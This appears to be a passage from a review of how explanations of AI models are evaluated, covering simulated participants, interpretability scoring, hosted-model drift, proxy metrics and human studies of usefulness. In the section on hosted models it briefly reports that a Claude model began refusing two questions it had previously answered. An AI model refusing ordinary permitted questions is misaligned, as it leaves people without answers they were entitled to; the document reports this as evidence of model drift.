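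$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\big],$$

where $\hat f$ gives the simulated answers, $N$ is the number of cases with only simulated answers, and $Y_i$ are the human answers on $n$ further cases. Suppose simulated nurses choose the right patient in 80 per cent of 2,000 cases. On another 200 cases, they are right 79 per cent of the time and real nurses 71 per cent. The correction is −8 points, so the estimate is 72 per cent.

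This removes the bias if both sets of cases represent the same population, but it may not greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Even with unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting, a correlation of $r$ between simulated and human answers reduces that number by a fraction $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9 per cent.

### Scoring descriptions of a model's features

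Language models also play the reader in automated interpretability, where the thing to be explained is a neuron or feature inside another language model. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity, not an input such as income. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activity into many patterns, of which only a few are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical scoring procedure:

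1. A program measures the feature's activation on every token (a word or part of one) in 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and rescales the values to between 0 and 10.
2. GPT-4 sees five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and writes a description of what the feature responds to.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the description and predicts the activations in five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
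4. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the score.

Suppose the description is "words about money" and the text is "The bank refused the loan". The second model predicts 8 for "bank" and "loan" and 0 for the other words. If the real activations are 2 for "bank", 8 for "loan" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.79. A program can measure the real activations directly, so the second model doesn't have to resemble a person, as a silicon participant does.

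The score still depends on choices that differ between papers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) shows the writing model 40 examples from ten levels of activation, not just the strongest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two open models write descriptions and test each other's, with writing and testing examples taken from separate articles. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a "simulation score", but there the model guesses how strongly a feature responds to a whole document, so that score is not comparable with the one above.

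*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much such choices matter. It tested the simulation score described above, along with detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model decides whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model decides whether marked words fit the description. The table gives the intraclass correlation when one choice varies, for features from a small model and a larger one. Values below 0.50 are considered poor.

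| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the simulation scores of individual features a lot, though the averages over all features stayed fairly stable. Low agreement between corpora is less worrying, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. The same model did all the scoring, so the table doesn't show what would happen with another scorer. A protocol should fix both models, their prompts, the corpus and the rule for choosing examples, and use several random draws.

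A test with fixed settings can still have a hidden flaw that affects every run. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about such features. Texts that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked words on average, while texts that did had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marked words and the number expected in non-activating texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text). The language models, which read the descriptions, reached 0.838.

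The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen equalised the marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original scorer still available barely changed. Chen therefore concludes only that a high score on such data is weak evidence by itself about the description, not that published rankings are wrong. Papers should report the best score that a rule can get without using the description. They should also test shuffled descriptions, which play the same role as placebic explanations in a human study. In Chen's test on texts without these clues, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it was given the right descriptions and at 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones.

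### Hosted models change

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so a team that uses one can't keep a copy. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the provider may change the weights, the hidden instructions, the way the software splits text into tokens, or the numerical precision. Even the number of requests processed together can change the answers, because it affects rounding.

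*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave hosted GPT models the same prediction task for 18 months. After the provider made a change in November 2024, one model's typical error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day. Using an exact version name may not prevent such shifts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour changed between June and August, although the provider documents the model's name as a fixed version. The model also began refusing two questions it had previously answered.

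Providers also retire models. Chen could no longer run one of the two original scorers and had to replace it with a different model. Kenny and colleagues list exact version names for 12 of their 14 models. The other two, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, are the two that scored −0.50 on improving the classifier. Without exact version names, another team can't be sure of testing the same versions. Kenny and colleagues included five open-weight models partly because anyone can store their files.

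### What to freeze

A study with silicon participants needs everything that a human study needs, plus the following:

| Choice | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One open-weight model, with its exact file and any compression; one hosted model, with its full version name and the date of every run |
| Prompt | The complete text, including any persona, the way charts become text, and what the model remembers between questions; two rewordings chosen in advance |
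| Temperature | 1.0, with all other sampling settings and the limit on answer length |
| Sample count | 300 per condition, or a rule for stopping |
| Answers | All raw outputs published; a rule for invalid answers and refusals |
| Human check | At least two human studies of similar tasks, one of which found no difference |

Requiring every team to use the same model would make results easier to compare, but it would tie the field to that model's biases, and the model will soon be outdated. Teams can avoid most of this problem by using a shared open-weight model as a common reference alongside a newer model of their choice.

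The rewordings matter even though Kenny and colleagues found that small edits had little effect. They changed one to five words in prompts for GPT-5 mini, and its most common answer stayed the same for 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition. They tested only one model on one task and did not try larger changes, such as reordering the answer options.

Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. At 0, repeated runs give nearly the same answer, so they add little information. At 1.0, the setting Kenny and colleagues used, answers vary more, but not necessarily in the way that different people's answers do. A hundred runs are more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people, so they can't be counted as a hundred participants.

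The Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues would be a good choice for the human check. If a model learns no more from the actionable explanations than from the placebic ones, or clearly benefits from the placebic ones, teams should not use it to screen similar explanations. Newer models' training data may include the published results, so unpublished pilot data would be a safer test. In the triage study, a team could pilot a few explanations with 30 nurses, confirm that the model reproduces any large differences, and then use it to narrow 20 candidates to three for the full study.

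## Do good scores show that explanations are useful?

Using easy-to-compute scores to narrow 20 explanation methods to three makes sense only if the methods that score well are also the ones that help people. A loan officer may ignore a perfectly faithful explanation, misread it, or gain nothing from it because the right decision was obvious without it. An explanation that helps the officer catch the model's mistakes may also be useless to an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan.

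### Usefulness for a purpose

Kenny and colleagues chose the five human studies on which they tested silicon participants to represent five purposes: improving a model, teaching a person, calibrating reliance, advising people on what to do, and keeping them engaged with a system. The outcome differs between purposes, but the measure can have the same form each time:

$$V_p(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(h,f)\sim\rho}\big[\phi_p(h,f,e)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(h,f)\sim\rho}\big[\phi_p(h,f,\varnothing)\big].$$

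Here $e$ is the kind of explanation, $h$ is a person, $f$ is a model, and $\rho$ is the population of people and models that the claim covers. The outcome for purpose $p$ is $\phi_p$, and $\varnothing$ is the control condition. Kenny and colleagues define the first term and recommend comparing it with a group that gets no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the difference itself, with accuracy as the outcome. If officers catch 40 per cent of wrongful denials with explanations and 32 per cent without them, the explanations raise that rate by 8 percentage points. A study that used only one loan model supports that claim only for that model.

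| Purpose | Outcome | What the protocol must record |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Performance of the model after a developer has changed it | The starting model, the changes allowed, the number of attempts, and test data that participants never see |
| Teaching | The person's later performance without the AI | Prior knowledge, practice cases, and the time between learning and test |
| Calibrating reliance | Accuracy of the person and the model together | The accuracy of each alone, and separate results for right and wrong advice |
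| Advising on action | Whether people follow the advice, multiplied by the benefit if they do | Actions taken or only intended, the follow-up period, and the model version that judges the new application |
| Sustaining engagement | How much people use the system | Observed use or stated intention, and the length of observation |

Advice that more applicants would follow can still get fewer of them a loan. Suppose 20 per cent of denied applicants would follow advice to cut their debt by 9,000, and the lender would then approve all of them. If the advice were to cut it by only 3,000, 60 per cent would follow it, but the lender would approve only a quarter of those. The harder advice gets 20 applicants in 100 a loan and the easier advice gets 15, although a survey of willingness would favour the easier advice. A team should measure willingness and approval on the same applicants, because separate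 rates don't show how much the two groups overlap. If half would follow the advice and half would be approved if they followed it, the share in both groups could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

Engagement is the purpose most likely to conflict with the user's interests, since a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a bad recommendation. In the study that Kenny and colleagues adapted, people rated how likely they were to see a film after reading one of 21 explanations. Explanations based on similar users' ratings scored highest, and statistical ones scored lowest. The study didn't measure whether anyone went to see the film or enjoyed it.

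A 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that results on simplified tasks did not predict results on the actual decision task. Participants also preferred the decision aid with which they performed worse. A protocol can therefore use the same form of measure everywhere, but the task has to come from the intended use, even though one standard task for each purpose would let all teams compare their methods.

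### Do proxy metrics agree with people?

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the most detailed tests. The test used HotpotQA, a public competition in which a program answers a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and, as its explanation, selects the sentences that support the answer. A leaderboard ranks the programs by joint-F1, which measures how closely the answer and the sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

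The study covered ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that gives random answers with the correct supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowd workers saw 25 questions answered by one system, so each system had five raters. They rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct (its utility) and whether it helped them understand how the model found the answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

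Most rank correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. In the published averages for the nine real systems with a leaderboard rank, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between joint-F1 and usability is 0.61, but between joint-F1 and utility it is −0.20. The leaderboard was therefore a fair guide to which systems people liked using, but not to which explanations helped them check an answer.

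Noise in the ratings may account for part of this. On a seven-point scale, eight of the nine systems had average utility ratings between 5.8 and 6.3, while the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88. With five raters per system, the order of such similar averages is largely due to chance. But the participants weren't answering at random, because their ratings of whether the answers were correct closely followed the automatic answer scores.

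The artificial system with random answers and correct sentences had a joint-F1 of 0.02, close to the worst possible. Its explanations still scored 5.4 out of 7 for helping people decide whether the answer was correct, presumably because the correct sentences made it easy to see that the answer was wrong. But they scored 2.1 for helping people understand how the model had found its answer. A single proxy metric can't accurately reflect both ratings, and more raters wouldn't solve this problem.

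Schuff and colleagues also found that the leaderboard score became less informative over time. They computed its correlation with the human ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moved the window forward. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. That is plausible, but each window contained only a few systems, because the ten real systems were spread over about three years. Later systems may also have had such similar scores that there was little variation left to correlate with the ratings.

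Older studies they review support the same conclusion. Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of written explanations for answers about images, and the best score had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. Clinciu and colleagues studied plain-language explanations of a type of statistical model, and the best of 11 scores had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings. The human ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82, so the people were measuring something fairly consistent that the scores did not capture.

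All of these scores compare an explanation with one that people wrote or selected. They measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so their poor record doesn't show that Deletion or infidelity would do equally badly. A faithfulness metric needs its own test, such as whether people predict the model's outputs better when they see explanations with higher scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* came close to such a test in an experiment with artificial time series that controlled how correct the explanations were. Many participants couldn't predict well even with fully correct explanations.

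A common proxy metric for counterfactual advice is the size of the recommended change. In Tominaga and colleagues' study of loan plans, one of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted, willingness to act correlated moderately with smaller changes. This gives the metric some support, but only for the "follows" factor in the product, which is whether people act on the advice.

### Studies that measured an outcome

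The best evidence that explanations can help comes from studies that measured what people did with them. In EXMOS, by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), 70 healthcare professionals tried to make a diabetes classifier more accurate by changing its training data. One group saw information about the data, including quality problems, another saw SHAP importance scores and decision rules, and a third saw everything. According to Kenny and colleagues, the group that saw everything improved the classifier significantly more than either of the others, and the group with SHAP scores and rules improved it least.

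All three groups had some kind of explanation, so the study can show which was best for the task, but not how much the professionals would have improved the classifier by trial and error without an explanation. The group that did best also had the most information, so its advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the combination.

To test whether explanations help people learn, Warren and colleagues trained people to judge blood alcohol levels and then tested them on new cases. The control group got 59.0 per cent right. Counterfactual explanations raised this by 4.6 percentage points and causal ones by 2.4. These gains are small given the favourable conditions. The "AI" was a known formula for blood alcohol, so the explanations could be exactly right about both the model and real blood alcohol levels.

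Confirming small gains requires many participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a team would need about 170 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 4.6-point gain over the control group. Detecting the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of explanation would take about 740 per group.

Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice to people predicting incomes from a table and professions from short biographies. Highlighting the important features didn't improve people's overall performance on either task, but showing similar past cases did. According to Kenny and colleagues, though, the control group got no AI advice. If so, the comparison measures the combined effect of the advice and the examples. Measuring what the examples add would require a group that gets the same advice without them.

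### Explanations in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations on a real car with a safety driver. The car's planner scores 146 possible paths and takes the best one. Their method, CW-Net, replaces the last step of the scoring. The network estimates the probabilities of several concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", then scores the path from those probabilities alone. The driver sees the probabilities for the chosen path.

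On a private track, a self-driving car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The car still stopped there after the team removed the cone. In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had no access to information about cyclists and that an emergency system had been stopping the car.

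These explanations did badly on an ordinary accuracy test. On held-out data, the concept estimates had a precision of 23 per cent, so most concepts the network reported were absent, and the estimates for cyclists were close to useless. The explanations still helped the driver because they accurately showed what the planner had failed to learn. A team that filtered explanations by how well they matched the scene would have discarded them.

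The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 people, using recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the explanations, and the control group saw figures about the car's motion, which gave them a similar amount to read. Participants answered questions about what the car had detected, why it behaved as it did, and what it would do if something in the scene changed.

| Question, for surprising events | Effect of explanations ($d$) | 95% interval |
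|---|---|---|
| What has the car detected? | 1.29 | 0.86 to 1.72 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.41 |
| What would it do if the scene changed? | 0.61 | 0.20 to 1.01 |

The last row is the most important because, in the first row, the display almost reveals the answer to the question. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.61 means that a random person with explanations would score higher than a random person without them about two times in three. For unsurprising events, the team found no significant effect after correcting for multiple tests.

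This is unusually good evidence because the study used real recordings, a task with right answers and a control group given contentless information. But it doesn't show that explanations make driving safer. The participants watched recordings and did not have to take over a car, and the researchers chose the surprising events. One of the track tests also used a simpler version of CW-Net whose concept estimates don't determine the car's decisions, so that test is weaker evidence about faithful explanations.

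### When explanations don't help

Many participants in other studies hardly look at the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In most groups, the suggestion came with an explanation. In the second round, one explanation included a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

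Participants who missed the hidden instruction were not necessarily careless. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A protocol should therefore record reading times and put any check of this kind in a case where the AI disagrees. Excluding everyone who failed the check would have left an unusual 13 per cent of participants and produced a misleading result.

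Across the 283 people in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one. These figures include 72 people who saw no explanations, so the rise does not by itself show that explanations helped. The AI alone was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73.3 per cent, so accepting every suggestion would have worked slightly better.

People who do read explanations can learn the wrong thing from them. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings in photographs. They received no help, correct advice alone, correct advice with correct explanations, or correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants given incorrect explanations did worse both while working with the AI and afterwards on their own, when they also gave flawed reasons for their choices.

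A study that tested only whether people accepted good advice could have missed that harm, so a claim that explanations teach people needs a test of how those people perform after the AI is removed. Even a faithful explanation can do this harm if the classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as the grey sky in photographs of Gothic churches.

Explanations can also have opposite effects on the same decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people AI advice on a price classification task, with or without attributions. Greater transparency was directly associated with people giving up fewer correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. But it also raised their trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both led them to accept more wrong advice. These indirect effects are less certain than the effect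 of the explanations themselves, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random but not the trust. If the indirect effects are real, two teams could find opposite overall effects depending on how much their participants trusted the AI to begin with.

Explanations can help people in ways that a quiz about the model would not measure. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Explanations of the AI's general logic gave them a more accurate sense of their own ability, which improved their delegation decisions.

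### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis can pool these mixed results into an average effect, but that average depends heavily on what the studies compare. Suppose a loan officer is right in 65 per cent of cases alone, 71 per cent with a model's advice, and 72 per cent when that advice is explained, while the model alone is right in 73 per cent. A paper could accurately report that explained advice raised the officer's accuracy by 7 points, that the explanations added 1 point, or that the officer with explained advice was 1 point less accurate than the model alone.

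*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the most recent figures, dated 26 October 2026. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is narrower and deals directly with explanations. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), started from the inconsistent results of individual studies.

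| Comparison | Source | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI and people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | $g = 0.53$ (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI and the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | $g = -0.35$ (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| People with explained advice and people alone | *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* | Positive |
| People with explained advice and people with unexplained advice | *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* | Small |

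The measure $g$ is a standardised difference, like $d$, with a correction for small samples. Only the last row isolates the effect of adding an explanation. The same meta-analysis found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true gain may be smaller still. The meta-analysis also found no significant difference between types of explanation.

Vaccaro and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this compares different studies, not groups within the same study. The AI systems that gave explanations may also have been better in other ways, or their users may have been more motivated. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such study characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.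 The small average from direct comparisons is better evidence of what explanations add.

The negative figure in the second row is somewhat uncertain too, because only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without AI. The effects varied enormously between studies, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any one application. But a 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, also found a negative effect (−0.23) in an almost entirely different set of studies. An evaluation that omits the AI's own accuracy may give a good score to an arrangement that performs worse than the AI alone. In lending, there may be other reasons to keep an officer involved, but the protocol should then name and measure them.

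Explanations may be able to help people more than a low average suggests. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two studies, on spotting deceptive texts and on judging the sentiment of texts, and estimated that people who used explanations effectively could gain roughly 10 and 15 per cent in accuracy over the AI's prediction alone. Most of that gain would come from helping people get more out of the text itself. In the study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions. Estimating the possible gain helps a team decide whether to look for a better explanation or help people use the one they have.

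### What a claim of usefulness needs

A defensible claim might be: "Experienced loan officers catch a larger share of the model's wrongful denials when its advice comes with SHAP attributions than when the same advice comes without explanations." This specifies a purpose (calibrating reliance), the intended users, a control condition and an outcome. If the team wrote the claim down before collecting data, readers also know that it wasn't picked afterward as the best result from many comparisons.

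Each part limits what the team may conclude. In the data from Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so a result from crowd workers may not apply to loan officers. Loan officers who catch more wrongful denials could also overturn more rightful ones, and the protocol should specify how many of those errors the lender would accept.

The team relies on a proxy metric when it makes claims about explanations that people in the study didn't see. Suppose it revises its method after the study and reports a higher faithfulness score. To claim that the new version is also more useful, the team needs evidence that people catch more wrongful denials when explanations have higher faithfulness scores. The best evidence comes from measuring both the score and the number of wrongful denials caught across a set of explanation methods.

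As with silicon participants, ranking three methods correctly proves little. With five methods, a random ranking would be correct, or have just one neighbouring pair swapped, only about 4 per cent of the time. The methods should also be serious candidates. Nearly any metric can separate real explanations from random ones, so including a few random explanations can produce a strong correlation even if the metric can't separate the real ones from each other.

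Schuff and colleagues add that any such validation holds for one group of users and needs repeating as new methods appear. A correlation found in 2022 between a score and crowd workers' ratings is therefore very weak evidence that explanations with good scores will help a lender in 2026.

### Testing in stages

The obvious objection is cost. With 178 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, testing 20 explanation methods and a control group would take 3,738 people. Hardly anyone could do that with loan officers or nurses. Many papers don't need to, because a faster way of computing Shapley values only has to produce the same values. When a team does want to claim usefulness for the best of many methods, it can work in stages:

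1. Reject explanations that fail a test with a known answer, such as ones that stay the same when the model's weights are random.
2. Rank the rest with a proxy metric or silicon participants, using a task that matches the purpose.
3. Try a shortlist with a small number of people, mainly to find confusing instructions and explanations that nobody understands.
4. Run the full study with the intended users, the shortlisted methods and a control condition.

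Kenny and colleagues similarly recommend testing methods on silicon participants first, then running human pilots for those that perform best. They also advise deciding in advance what difference between methods would be too small to matter. The team can then conclude from the simulation that two methods are practically equivalent, and choose the one that is more faithful or uses fewer resources.

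Screening methods by a proxy score can discard the most useful one without anyone finding out. How often this happens depends on how well the proxy tracks usefulness. Suppose both follow a normal distribution and a team keeps the five methods with the highest proxy scores out of 20. If the correlation between proxy and usefulness is 0.3, about the highest that Kayser and colleagues found, the most useful method survives slightly less than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the five were chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.6, it survives about 70 per cent of the time.

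In the HotpotQA data, a team that kept only the top four of the nine ranked systems by joint-F1 would have dropped four of the five systems that tied for the highest utility rating. One of these, IRC, was 63rd on the full leaderboard. The differences in utility were tiny, so the team might not have lost much, but the screening would not have helped it find the most useful systems.

A small pilot can also lead a team to discard a useful method. With 30 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. The effect on people's predictions in the self-driving car study was smaller than that. A team should use a pilot to remove only methods that clearly fail.

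One safeguard is to add two of the rejected methods, chosen at random, to the full study. Five shortlisted methods, two rejected ones and a control group would take 1,424 people, or 38 per cent of the number needed to test every method. Two rejected methods are too few to show that the screening worked, but if either does as well as the shortlisted ones, the screening has failed and the team should test more of the rejected methods before it chooses the best one.
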